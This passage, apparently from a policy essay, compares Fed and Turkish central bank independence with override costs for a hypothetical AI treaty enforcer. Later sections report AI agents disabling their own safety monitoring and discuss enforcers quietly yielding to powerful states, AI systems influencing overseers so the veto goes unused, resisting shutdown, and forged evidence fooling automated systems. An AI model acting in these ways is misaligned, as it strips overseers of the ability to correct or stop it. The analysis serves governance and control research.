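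The Fed cut interest rates three times between September and December 2025, and Cook voted for all three cuts, though Trump wanted much lower rates. The cuts are weak evidence that the pressure worked, because slowing hiring gave the Fed an ordinary reason to make them. The Justice Department's investigation of Powell in early 2026 concerned brief testimony about a building renovation. Rugaber (2026) reported in *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* that a judge threw out the subpoenas and the department later dropped the case.

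### The rulings of 29 June 2026

The Supreme Court decided two cases about dismissal on the same day. *Trump v. Slaughter* concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. A statute allowed the president to dismiss commissioners only for cause, and Trump had dismissed her without cause. The Court held by six votes to three that this protection violated the separation of powers, and overruled a 1935 decision that had allowed it. In *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now*, Sherman (2026) explains that the same logic applies to other agencies, including those that oversee labour relations and product safety.

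The Court voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continues. The majority also held that the Fed's for-cause protection is constitutional, although the government had not disputed this. That holding relied on the history of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had put largely beyond the president's control. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1790 that such a bank needed private directors who could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies". Kydland and Prescott made a similar case for binding policymakers almost two centuries later.

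Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in Cook's case, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Fed as the only exception, for now, to the rule that presidents can fire senior executive officers at will. The law professor Kathryn Judge, quoted in Rugaber's *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means* (2026), thinks being the only exception weakens the Fed, because the Court has undermined the general principle of independent, non-political judgement.

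The exception also has limits. The majority upheld the Fed with its existing powers but did not suggest that Congress could add regulatory powers that have little to do with monetary policy. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that several justices raised questions about how much executive power officials with this protection may hold.

### What "for cause" now means

The government argued that "cause" meant any concern the president had about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, and that no court could review the president's decision. Cook argued that the term meant only poor performance in office or ineligibility, so private conduct before she joined the Fed could never count. The Supreme Court found the government's definition too lenient and Cook's too strict.

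The Court instead set a "substantial threshold". Whether a president has cause depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. A judge must ask whether the allegation shows that the governor is unfit or whether the president simply wants a "more congenial" replacement. The majority thought a weaker test would also affect governors who kept their jobs, because they would vote on interest rates knowing that any past mistake could become a pretext for firing them.

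The Court was more definite about procedure. Before dismissing a governor, the president must explain the evidence and give the governor a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. An exchange of documents can be enough. Courts may then review the decision, and may keep the governor in office during the review. This last power matters most in practice, because a president gains little from a dismissal if the governor stays in office for another year or more.

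The Court did not resolve the central dispute, which was whether Cook had done what Trump alleged and whether that would be sufficient cause to remove her. It confirmed in a footnote that the president may try again to remove her if he follows the proper procedure. The Court also did not settle whether a president may demote a chair who remains a governor. The Federal Reserve Act gives the chair a four-year term but does not mention removal from that post. Congress could answer these questions itself by listing the permitted causes, specifying how a hearing must work, or abolishing for-cause protection altogether, according to the Congressional Research Service.

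### A second attempt

Trump promised "appropriate action" against Cook on the day of the ruling. On 9 October he set up a "committee of inquiry" to examine the mortgage allegations. President Taft had used a panel of the same name before firing two customs officials, and the Supreme Court had mentioned Taft's panel as an example of a more formal procedure than the law requires. *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that the committee planned to hold a private hearing and publish a transcript. Cook's lawyers had said that she made an "inadvertent error" and that other documents described one of the properties as a holiday home.

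All three members of the committee are Trump appointees, and one, the economic adviser Kevin Hassett, had already said that Trump had cause to fire Cook. Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026) reported that the two sides jointly asked the district judge in early November to pause the lawsuit. Cook then refused to attend the hearing the administration had set for 14 December.

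According to ABC News, the administration had warned that the committee might draw adverse inferences if Cook stayed away. A hearing before people who have already made up their minds could satisfy the requirement for notice and a chance to respond, yet give her little protection. Her main protection is the court review that would follow a second dismissal.

### Kevin Warsh as chair

Trump could also influence the Fed through appointments. Kevin Warsh, his choice to succeed Powell, became chair on 22 May 2026. While seeking the job, Warsh had said that the Fed could lower interest rates. But the war with Iran had pushed up petrol prices, and inflation on the Fed's preferred measure reached 3.7% in July.

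According to Rugaber's *Warsh likely to side with financial markets over Trump* (2026), the Fed left its rate unchanged in late July, Warsh gave little explanation, and by September investors had pushed up long-term interest rates. Mortgage rates had risen too, so holding the Fed's rate down was not making it cheaper to buy a house. On 16 September the Fed raised its rate by a quarter of a point to about 3.9%, its first increase in more than three years, according to CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation* (2026).

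The increase is good evidence that an appointee may disappoint the president who chose him. It is weaker evidence about Warsh himself, because the chair has only one of the 12 votes on the rate-setting committee, and Trump and some of his advisers blamed the other members for forcing the increase. The Fed then left its rate unchanged on 28 October, six days before the midterm elections. *Federal Reserve expected to tap brakes on rate hikes* (Mueller, 2026) reported that Trump's allies had urged the Fed not to raise rates so close to the vote, but central banks often pause between increases for ordinary reasons.

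On December 6, Trump was still demanding a "giant" rate cut, although traders saw a more than 95% chance that the Fed would raise its rate that week, according to Inquisitr's *Trump demands 'giant' Fed rate cut* (2026).

Other appointees have voted more as Trump wished. Stephen Miran joined the Fed's board in September 2025 while on leave from a White House post, and voted for larger interest rate cuts than his colleagues wanted at each of his first three meetings. He may have sincerely believed in those cuts, and a president can look for candidates who do.

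### Turkey's dismissed governors

Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey's president, has long argued that high interest rates cause inflation, the opposite of what most economists think. Since Turkey adopted an executive presidency in 2018, he has been able to replace the central bank's governor by decree, and he did so four times in four years.

| Governor | Replaced | Policy rate at start and end of term | Latest annual inflation on leaving | Lira per US dollar on leaving |
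|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murat Çetinkaya | 6 July 2019 | 7.5% to 24% | 15.7% | about 5.6 |
| Murat Uysal | 7 November 2020 | 24% to 10.25% | 11.9% | about 8.5 |
| Naci Ağbal | 20 March 2021 | 10.25% to 19% | 15.6% | about 7.2 |
| Şahap Kavcıoğlu | 9 June 2023 | 19% to 8.5% | 39.6% | about 23 |

Erdoğan wanted lower interest rates and dismissed Çetinkaya after he refused to cut them. His successor, Uysal, cut rates by 4.25 points within three weeks. Inflation was falling at the time, so the first cuts did little visible harm, but the lira later fell to a record low and Erdoğan replaced Uysal as well.

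Ağbal, a former finance minister from Erdoğan's party, was stricter than his background suggested. He raised the interest rate to 19%, and the lira recovered. Erdoğan dismissed him two days after the last increase. When markets reopened, the lira fell by as much as 15% before recovering part of the loss.

Kavcıoğlu began cutting rates in September 2021. The next month Erdoğan removed three members of the bank's rate-setting committee, and a week later the committee cut the rate by two percentage points. The lira lost about 44% of its value against the dollar that year. Inflation peaked at 85.5% in October 2022, when the bank's rate was 10.5%. Rising energy prices explain only part of that inflation, because they were rising everywhere and inflation in the euro area was 10.6% that month.

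Investors punished these decisions quickly, but people with wages and savings in lira bore most of the cost, and Erdoğan won re-election in May 2023. Turkey's case illustrates why Obstfeld insisted that the policymaker should personally bear the penalty for breaking a monetary commitment.

Erdoğan's power over appointments also made it easy to change course. In June 2023 he appointed Hafize Gaye Erkan, who raised the rate from 8.5% to 45% by the following January. The correction came almost two years after the damaging cuts began, and Ağbal's dismissal had given people a reason to doubt that higher rates would last. Supporters of an override that is easy to use could still point to how quickly rates rose after Erkan's appointment.

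An appointee's independence matters much more when dismissal is difficult. Ağbal and Warsh both raised rates against the wishes of the presidents who appointed them. Ağbal lost his job within two days, while Warsh was still chair in December. Cook was still voting more than 15 months after Trump tried to fire her.

### The cheapest route

A politician who wants looser policy will compare the available routes. Suppose route *i* costs *cᵢ* to try and works with probability *pᵢ*, and success is worth *b*. The route is worth trying if *b* is greater than *cᵢ*/*pᵢ*, so the effective override cost is the lowest *cᵢ*/*pᵢ* among all the routes. The numbers below are only illustrative.

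| Route | Cost of trying | Chance of success | Effective cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statute | 3 | 75% | 4 |
| Dismissal without court review | 0.2 | 50% | 0.4 |
| Dismissal with court review | 0.3 | 20% | 1.5 |
| Appointing a loyalist | 0.15 | 25% | 0.6 |

Without court review, dismissal is the easiest route, and a government that would gain 0.5 from looser policy will try it. Court review raises the cost of dismissal to 1.5, but the effective override cost rises only to 0.6, because appointing a loyalist is now easiest. That is just enough to deter this government. Making a new statute ten times harder to pass would not change either result, because legislation is not the easiest route in either case.

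An expiry date can also make a central bank easier to end. Congress chartered the Second Bank of the United States for a limited period, so Andrew Jackson could end it without a repeal. He vetoed the renewal in 1832, and after the charter expired, the country had no central bank for almost 80 years.

The formula treats all the routes as equally useful, but they work at different speeds. Filling seats as they become vacant is too slow to revive much of the inflation bias, and it gives voters some influence over the bank. Drafters might therefore make all the fast routes about equally hard to use and leave the slow ones open. Fed governors' staggered 14-year terms keep appointments slow only if presidents cannot create vacancies at will. The seven governors hold a majority of the committee's 12 votes, so a president who could do that could quickly appoint a majority.

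### Disputes about motive

Lohmann argued that a government could hardly pass off the dismissal of a central banker as a misunderstanding. A misconduct standard gives the government another explanation. Trump can say he is removing a dishonest official, Cook can say Trump wants lower interest rates, and voters who have not seen the mortgage documents cannot easily tell who is right. Many will probably believe the side they already support, which makes the audience cost smaller.

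Both explanations could be true. A president might have real evidence of misconduct but pursue it only because of how the governor votes. Under the Supreme Court's test, judges must separate the two, which is difficult when the same person makes the accusation, appoints the panel that hears it and nominates the successor. Under the district judge's rule, only conduct in office counts. That would be easier to apply, but it would protect a governor who had hidden a serious crime before taking the job.

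Another solution is to separate the power to remove an official from the power to choose a successor. Under the European Central Bank's statute, only the EU's Court of Justice can remove a member of the Executive Board for serious misconduct, and only if the bank's own governing bodies ask it to. Governments still choose the successor, but they cannot start a removal. The weakness is that colleagues may be reluctant to report one another.

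By extrapolation, a state facing sanctions from an AI enforcer would probably allege a malfunction, whether or not it believed there was one. A treaty could let any member report a fault but have a separate technical panel decide whether to suspend the system. The reporting state would have no say in choosing the replacement software or the engineers who maintain it, so it would gain less from a false report.

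## How costly overriding an AI enforcer should be

A technical panel could decide whether an AI enforcer had malfunctioned, but a treaty's drafters would still have to decide how much states should lose if they overrule the system without the panel's support. Drafters could avoid this question by leaving decisions to people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a detailed draft treaty, leaves them to an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. Three other proposals use AI to make promises between states more believable, though each differs from an enforcer that punishes breaches.

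### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes building treaty obligations into the AI agents that work for governments. Such an agent would follow its government's instructions unless they breached a designated treaty. Before acting, it would look for provisions that the action might violate, compare plausible readings of them, and consult the rulings of any arbitral body attached to the treaty. It would refuse to act if a breach seemed too likely.

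This scheme involves no sanctions. The treaty limits what a state's own agents will do, so it does not depend on anyone's willingness to punish violations. A state that pauses a treaty-following agent loses the agent's help but still cannot use it to break the treaty, whereas states that switch off an enforcer cancel the penalty. Maas and Olasunkanmi expect governments to keep the power to pause their agents at a moment's notice, and this would do the treaty little harm.

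The dangerous override would be a state secretly replacing its agents with others that ignored the treaty. Other states would need to check that nobody had altered the approved software and that no hidden data centre was running something else. Maas and Olasunkanmi leave much of this problem open, and consider today's agents too unreliable for the scheme. They would also let a human tribunal settle what the treaty means, but they warn that states might withdraw if its rulings strayed too far from what those states had intended.

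### Promises backed by a state's own assets

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. In their basic model, even an aggressive state keeps its promise if it would lose at least as much as it would gain by breaking it. Barro and Gordon's condition for a credible monetary rule has the same form. The state must also suffer the loss only if it breaks the promise. Spending money in advance proves little, because an aggressive state would spend it too.

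Lohmann thought that audience costs, the political penalties for publicly breaking a promise, protect central banks, but Patell and Guest doubt that they would be large enough to protect an AI enforcer. Voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if their own country benefited, and a state with overwhelming power might care little about its reputation abroad. One alternative is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the state forfeits if it breaks its promise. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely.

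A more speculative idea is automatic punishment, such as a device that would cut the power to important military data centres if it detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was partly similar. Any participant could notify the UN Security Council of a serious breach, and UN sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution to stop them. Patell and Guest are unsure whether an automatic system should have a similar way to halt the punishment. A powerful state might use it to escape, but without it a false alarm could be disastrous.

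Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make the promise very hard or impossible to break. In the terms used for central banks, these would make *c* prohibitive. For example, an AI system might refuse certain requests and also refuse to help build a successor that would accept them. They warn that such guarantees would suppress people's ability to change an AI system's goals, which many researchers consider necessary for preventing accidents, and that the same technology could entrench badly chosen principles.

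All these measures bind the state that adopts them. But an enforcer would have to punish several states, and the other states might not want it to.

### The night watchman

Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, comes closer to describing a separate enforcer. Neyman imagines that the major powers agree to build an artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, and limit its job to keeping the peace. If a state prepared an invasion, the night watchman would warn it that the attack would fail and, if necessary, destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. The night watchman would also prevent anyone from building a rival system that could overpower it.

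The night watchman prevents breaches by force, so it relies less on states expecting a penalty to last. It would block attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through a procedure agreed in advance. Neyman thinks amending its duties or retiring it should require a consensus of the major powers, and suggests a panel of people, possibly with AI assistance, to settle ambiguous cases. Another option is to divide the work between systems, with one choosing an action, a second checking that it is within the agreed limits, and a third carrying it out.

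Like the unanimity rule that protects the European Central Bank, a consensus requirement makes *c* very high and would let one power block a repair. This matters less if, as Neyman assumes, people have learned to build AI systems they can trust. Several commenters on the proposal feared a permanent global authority, and one asked who would oversee the enforcer.

### From inflation to sanctions

None of these proposals specifies how large *c* should be. The monetary models offer a way to think about it, though the following illustration is not a published result. It uses the earlier example of a treaty that limits a weapon, but with several parties, who can jointly override the enforcer.

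| Monetary policy | AI enforcer |
|---|---|
| Temptation to create surprise inflation | Temptation to spare a violator |
| Inflation that wage bargainers expect | Chance that a would-be violator sees of escaping its sanction |
| Economic shock | Mistaken sanction |
| Override cost, *c* | Override cost, *c* |

A state that considers cheating will compare its gain, *g*, with the sanction it expects. Let *p* be the chance that the enforcer detects the breach, *S* the harm the sanction would do to the violator, and *q* the chance that the parties lift a deserved sanction because that is convenient for them. The threat deters the state if

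p·S·(1 − q) > g

Unlike the fixed chance of a broken promise in Schaumburg and Tambalotti's model, *q* falls as *c* rises.

Let *p* be 0.9, *S* be 10 and *g* be 6. If the parties never lifted a deserved sanction, a violator would expect to lose 9, which is more than enough to deter it. But sanctions also hurt the other parties' exporters and strain their alliances. Suppose their benefit from sparing a violator is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 6. They override whenever that benefit exceeds *c*, so *q* equals 1 − *c*/6. To deter violations, *q* must be below one third, so *c* must exceed 4.

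The same cost discourages the parties from correcting mistakes. Suppose the harm they suffer from a mistaken sanction is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. They will correct the mistake only if the harm exceeds *c*.

| Override cost, *c* | Chance of a convenient override, *q* | Sanction a violator expects | Errors that go uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 67% | 3 | 10% |
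| 4 | 33% | 6 | 20% |
| 6 | 0% | 9 | 30% |
| 20 | 0% | 9 | 100% |

When *c* is 4, the threat only just balances the violator's gain, and 20% of errors go uncorrected. These are the smallest errors and cause only 4% of the total harm. Raising *c* above 6 deters nobody else, because the parties already have no reason to lift a deserved sanction, and each further increase leaves larger errors uncorrected. A drafter unsure of the exact numbers should therefore set *c* somewhat above 4, but has no reason to make it prohibitive unless the temptation to spare violators might be much larger than it seems.

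An enforcer that nobody can correct may even deter less, because states have less reason to comply if complying states often suffer mistaken sanctions. With *c* at 20 and the same sanction of 10 for the innocent and the guilty, the threat would no longer deter once a complying state had more than a 30% chance of a mistaken sanction. An error rate that high is unlikely in a system that states had agreed to use, but a lower one would still weaken the threat.

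If *B* is the largest benefit the parties could get from sparing a violator, the condition becomes

c > B·g / (p·S)

as long as the sanction would deter the violator if nobody ever lifted it. Better detection allows a lower *c*, but only slightly in this example, since perfect detection would reduce the minimum from 4 to 3.6. If *p* fell below 0.6, no override cost would be high enough. Doubling the sanction would halve the necessary *c* if *B* stayed the same. But a heavier sanction probably disrupts the other parties' trade more too, and if *B* also doubled, *c* would still have to exceed 4.

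A state might also escape by leaving the treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a notice period of four months for withdrawing from a treaty that limits the computing power used to train AI. The fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken about that long, so the members could respond if a state outside the treaty began to catch up. With an enforcer, the same period could be too short. If the sanction of 10 were spread evenly over a year and ended when the violator left, it could give notice at once and suffer only a third of the sanction. The expected sanction would be 3, too little to deter a state that gains 6, however large *c* was. Sanctions for earlier breaches would therefore have to continue after a state withdrew.

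### A cheaper override for certified errors

A single *c* is crude because it is the same for honest corrections and for favours to a violator. Lohmann's idea of excused defection suggests lowering *c* when there is a good reason for the override. Suppose an independent panel examines disputed sanctions. Overriding costs the parties 1 if the panel certifies that the enforcer made an error, and 6 otherwise.

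If the panel recognises every error, only those whose harm is below 1 go uncorrected, or 5% of errors instead of 20%. If it never certifies a deserved sanction as an error, the parties never lift one, because they would gain at most 6 by doing so. The improvement comes entirely from the panel's ability to distinguish errors from deserved sanctions.

A real panel would make mistakes. Suppose it wrongly certifies a fraction *f* of the cases in which the parties merely want to spare a violator. A certified override costs 1, and at that cost the parties go ahead five times in six, so *q* is 5f/6. Deterrence survives as long as *f* is below 40%. The fee of 1 also helps here, because the limit would be 33% if certified overrides were free. A fee of 2 would raise the limit to 50%, but 10% of true errors would then go uncorrected.

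The panel may also miss true errors, which then cost 6 to correct. If it recognises more than 40% of true errors, fewer go uncorrected than with a single *c* of 4. But the errors it misses can be larger, so it has to recognise about 57% to reduce the total harm from uncorrected errors. These standards are fairly undemanding for a panel of experts with good evidence, but perhaps not for one under heavy political pressure.

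Finke considers a similar body, a council of experts that would decide when states could safely relax limits on AI. Governments might be reluctant to accept it because they could weigh the risks differently from the council or be more or less cautious. Finke suggests asking the council more specific questions instead, but notes that easily checked conditions often capture the real risk less accurately. A panel on enforcement errors faces the same choice. It could answer a narrow question, such as whether the objects in a satellite image were really missiles, without judging whether the treaty was wise. It would then have no authority to help when the enforcer had correctly applied a badly drafted rule, and the parties would have to use the more difficult override process.

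Drafters also need a way to set the two penalties, because nobody can fix audience costs at 1 or 6. An escrow arrangement like the one Patell and Guest describe would be more precise. Each state could deposit assets with a third party and forfeit a small part of them for voting for a certified override, or a large part for an uncertified one. The deposit would lose its effect if a state could take it back by force, or if economic growth made it trivial. States would also have to trust the third party to keep the forfeited assets, which recalls McCallum's objection that a contract can only move the temptation elsewhere.

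### The harm a faulty enforcer can do

The parties correct a mistake only if it harms them by more than *c*, so *c* is also the amount of harm a faulty enforcer can do unchecked. Raising *c* to make the threat more believable also raises this amount. Under a treaty that set *c* at 4, the parties would in effect accept any single error that did less than 4 units of harm.

The harm may be much greater if the states that can order an override bear only part of it. Suppose the enforcer wrongly sanctions a small country and the other parties bear only a quarter of the harm. With *c* at 4, they will not act until the total harm reaches 16. If the total is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, 80% of errors go uncorrected. This is a good reason to let the sanctioned state bring its case to the panel, and to make certified overrides easy enough that others will support one.

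Errors may not be random either. Patell and Guest point out that an adversary could try to deceive an automatic system with forged evidence. A state that knew the value of *c* could arrange a false accusation against a rival that would harm the other parties by slightly less than *c*. They would then have little reason to correct it, even if they suspected it was false.

If one override could permanently repair a recurring fault in the software, the parties would compare *c* with all the harm they expected the fault to do, rather than with the harm from a single mistaken sanction. With *c* at 4, a fault that did 0.5 of harm a year would be worth repairing if they expected it to last more than eight years and cared equally about every year. If each override cancelled only one sanction, they might never find an override worthwhile.

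Drafters could therefore make it easier to repair the enforcer than to lift a sanction. A repair that left existing sanctions in force would not help a state already under sanction, so the parties could not use it as a favour to that state. The panel could then review those sanctions one by one. A state planning a future breach might still propose a "repair" that made the system less likely to detect it, so the panel would have to test the new software before anyone installed it.

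### Giving way without being overridden

The calculations so far assume that the enforcer imposes every sanction its evidence supports. The central banker in Lohmann's model gives way to avoid an override, and an AI enforcer might come to do the same. For example, its engineers might retrain it after each override and unintentionally teach it to avoid sanctions that powerful states dislike.

Suppose *c* is 2 and the enforcer drops every case in which the parties would override it. The public record then contains no overrides. But two thirds of the violators it detects go unpunished, so the expected sanction is only 3 and a state that gains 6 from cheating will cheat. An enforcer can therefore lose its deterrent effect without anyone visibly interfering with it.

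Reducing a sanction just enough does less damage than dropping the case. If the parties' benefit from sparing a violator is proportional to the sanction, the enforcer can reduce the sanction until that benefit equals *c*. With *c* at 4, a violator would then expect to lose about 8.4, compared with 6 if the parties cancelled whole sanctions. With *c* at 1, it would expect to lose about 4.2, which is too little to deter it. Deterrence in this example requires a *c* above about 1.8. However, states would learn that complaints bring smaller penalties, and they would probably complain more.

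A record without overrides could also have a more worrying explanation. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that an AI system with a settled goal benefits from making people less likely to use their power to stop it. Even a system that correctly valued human welfare could have this incentive. Its goal would rule out killing people, but not influencing the few who held the override. Those people would keep their formal authority but never use it.

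Clark adds that a goal based on the total welfare of a large population gives very little weight to harm done to a small group of overseers. This is a problem for the certifying panel, because a dozen experts are easier to influence than dozens of governments. Drafters could reduce the risk by replacing the panel's members often and keeping the more demanding override open to governments that no longer trust the panel.

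Clark is describing incentives, not predicting how any particular system will behave. Clark assumes that the system sees no value in being corrected, and acknowledges that researchers disagree about how common such systems are. Under certain conditions, a system unsure of its own objectives would prefer to let people overrule it. Clark describes the task of alignment as "keeping the veto cheap to pay and expensive to evade". The two-price override is meant to achieve the first for honest corrections, but does nothing by itself to achieve the second.

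States would need evidence other than the number of overrides. They could compare the enforcer's sanctions with breaches their own intelligence services have found. The 2025 draft treaty supports independent efforts by the United States and China to verify compliance, and these could serve the same purpose. States could also test the enforcer on invented cases, as Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest for treaty-following agents. Giving it identical evidence about a powerful state and a weak one would show whether it treated them differently, provided it could not tell the test from a real case.

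## Where the comparison between central banks and an AI enforcer fails

States can test an AI enforcer on invented cases only if they can tell a good answer from a bad one. Legislators can usually judge a central bank's performance. If the target is 2% and inflation is 5%, they know something has gone wrong, and their own economists can tell them whether the bank's explanation makes sense. The overseers of a very capable AI system might not be able to judge its answers this way. An AI enforcer might also resist correction, do damage that nobody could reverse, and answer to rival governments instead of a single legislature.

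### Judging a more capable system

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government rely on the unstated assumption that governors and governed have roughly similar minds. To find out how much depends on this assumption, Rost imagines an AI system far more capable than any human institution, with limited powers set by a constitution. It might, for example, check compliance with a treaty.

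Rost uses central banks as the baseline for holding experts to account. Central banks publish minutes and hold press conferences (transparency), they justify their decisions to legislators (answerability), and their leaders can lose their jobs if the bank performs badly (sanctions). If one of these checks is weak, the others can still work. A bank that reveals little about its reasoning may still face hard questions in parliament, and the government may still decline to reappoint its governor.

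Rost expects the three checks to fail together when a system is far more capable than its overseers, because all of them depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate its work. Publishing the system's reasoning helps little if nobody can follow it. Overseers could not tell a sound justification from one that merely sounded convincing, so they would not know when to impose a sanction. This is worse than ordinary secrecy, because better tools might reveal hidden reasoning but would not help if it was too complex for any person to follow.

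Suppose, for illustration, that each of three checks misses 40% of serious faults. If the checks fail independently, all three miss about 6% of serious faults. If they always miss the same faults, 40% go undetected, and adding a fourth check of the same kind doesn't help.

Governments discipline a central bank mainly by changing the people who run it, and Rost points out that this has no equivalent when the agent is not a person. A new governor brings different opinions, but a new version of an AI system may share the old version's faults if the same engineers trained it by the same methods. Unlike a government replacing a governor, the system's operators can restore an earlier version, or run the old and new versions on the same cases before choosing between them, but someone still has to be able to tell which version did better.

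Overseers might instead judge a system by its results. Rost thinks this is the most promising way to make such authority legitimate, but a very capable system could predict which results people would measure and influence those results. Its actions would also change the world, so nobody would know what would have happened without it. If no state appeared to break a treaty for ten years, the enforcer might have deterred cheating, the states might have had no wish to cheat, or the enforcer might have missed the breaches.

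The best answer to Rost is to give the enforcer a narrow job. Rost suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can assess the outcomes, and having several systems check one another. Accusations are fairly easy to check. People might never find a hidden missile launcher among millions of satellite images, but inspectors can check the site once an AI system has pointed to it. Breaches that the enforcer overlooks are harder to find, and a second AI system would help only if it did not have the same blind spots.

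Rost also considers the objection that a system defined as beyond human understanding will inevitably fail a framework drawn from democratic theory. Rost replies that the framework gives varied results for existing institutions. Central banks largely pass on accountability, for example, while an algorithm that American courts use in sentencing partly fails on legitimacy. These results do distinguish between existing institutions, but the AI system still fails largely because of how Rost defined it. An enforcer whose findings inspectors could verify would be closer to a central bank than to the system Rost imagines.

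### When the enforcer might not comply

A central bank has no physical means of resisting a statute. Its governor can complain, resign or go to court, but the bank's staff and the commercial banks they deal with will normally follow the new law. An AI system might not follow a new law. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

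In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) argues that the law has always had to deal with people who refuse to comply, but until now could assume that machines would stay inert. Managers and engineers were behind Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests. A capable AI system could itself resist being stopped, or distort the evidence people use to decide whether to stop it. Perez adds that experiments show such behaviour is possible, not that it is common.

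Rost considers several reasons why a system might accept correction rather than resist it. The system might value being corrected, but ensuring that it does is the unsolved problem of alignment. Its design might make resistance impossible, but nobody has demonstrated such a design for a system this capable. It might be too weak to resist, but Rost set out to study a far more capable system. Rost leaves open a fourth possibility, that the system would work out for itself that keeping people's trust helped it do its job.

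If an AI enforcer does not reliably carry out overrides, the override cost, *c*, rises in a way that no treaty drafter would choose. In the earlier example, a *c* of 4 left 20% of mistaken sanctions uncorrected. Suppose the enforcer carried out only half of the overrides the parties ordered, and each attempt cost 4 whether or not it worked. Because an attempt would have only a 50% chance of working, the parties would attempt an override only if the harm exceeded 8. Half of those attempts would fail, leaving 70% of mistaken sanctions uncorrected. The share could be higher still, because a fault that caused a mistaken sanction might also cause the system to reject the correction.

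A treaty can reduce its dependence on the AI enforcer's cooperation. Perez points out that an AI model only produces output, which ordinary software has to turn into action. People can cut off that software by cancelling its passwords or closing its connections, whatever the model produces. By extrapolation, an enforcer that needed national customs officers to collect its punitive tariffs could not keep a sanction going once they stopped. This would make it more like a central bank, whose decisions also depend on other people carrying them out. But the officers could also refuse to collect tariffs that were deserved, which would give their government an easy way around the treaty's override procedure.

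Hardware could provide another external control. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with a built-in security processor that could prevent them from running without a signed licence from a government. A system on such chips would stop when the licence lapsed, even if it would have disobeyed an order to stop. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could fully trust the chips' protection against tampering, so they expect some inspections would still be necessary.

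### Damage that nobody can reverse

A central bank that raises interest rates too far can lower them at its next meeting. If an AI enforcer wrongly destroyed a state's missiles or bankrupted its exporters with an embargo, reversing the decision would not restore the missiles or the companies.

This contrast is easy to exaggerate. People who lose their jobs in an unnecessary recession may never recover the income, and savers who lose from unexpected inflation do not get their money back when inflation returns to target. Timing is a larger difference. A mistaken interest rate usually does its harm over a year or more, which gives a government time to notice and respond, whereas a sanction could do most of its harm within days. Perez makes a similar point about catastrophic harm from AI, which may happen too fast for courts or agencies to assemble the evidence.

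Suppose a mistaken sanction would do 10 units of harm. If the harm builds up evenly over a year, an override after one month prevents more than 9 units. If all the harm happens on the first day, the same override prevents none of it, even if *c* were zero.

Sanctions that nobody can reverse therefore need approval before they take effect. Haubrich and Ritter's argument for delaying an irreversible commitment applies to each sanction. A treaty could let the enforcer freeze a state's assets at once, have it return them with interest if a panel found a mistake, and require governments to approve anything more drastic. Waiting for approval would do little harm if the breach were reversible. But a state that could finish building a weapon while governments deliberated might gain more from it than it later lost to sanctions, and drafters would have to decide whether they feared a wrongful irreversible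 sanction more than one that came too late.

Stopping an enforcer can also do harm. Perez compares AI with process plants, where a sudden shutdown can cause the release operators were trying to prevent, so they must stop the process in a set order. If a system that counted two rivals' missiles stopped reporting during a crisis, each rival might suspect the other of rearming. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and other instruments for governing AI. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when the system could restart.

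### Rivals as joint overseers

Members of a legislature disagree, but they decide by vote, and the losers can try to reverse the decision after the next election. Parties to a treaty may be military rivals, and one of them may be the state under sanction. They have no common electorate to punish a bad override, and a party that dislikes a decision can stop participating. Finke notes that Russia suspended its participation in a nuclear arms treaty with the United States before the treaty expired, alleging that the Americans were not complying.

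Rivals also need evidence that the enforcer is fair. Anyone can read a central bank's statute, but Patell and Guest consider it an open technical problem for countries to show each other that their AI systems have particular properties.

Voting rules cannot fully solve rivalry between states. Suppose five states run an enforcer, and it has sanctioned one of them, which has two allies and two rivals among the others. If any three states can lift a sanction, the sanctioned state and its allies can lift this one even if the state is guilty. If the sanctioned state loses its vote but the treaty still requires three, its allies need the support of one rival. The two rivals can then keep the sanction in place even if they know it is a mistake.

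Rivalry between states also has an advantage, because it can make it harder for an accused state to override the enforcer. A government with a parliamentary majority can often override a central bank with the votes of its own supporters, who want the same boom before an election. An accused state's rivals have no such reason to help it, much as the Liberals in Canada's Senate had no reason to help Diefenbaker remove James Coyne. Governments with different interests can still share an independent institution, as they do with the European Central Bank. But when the bank sets an interest rate that suits Germany better than Spain, it isn't accusing Spain of anything, so Spain has less reason to fight the bank itself than an accused state would have to fight the enforcer.

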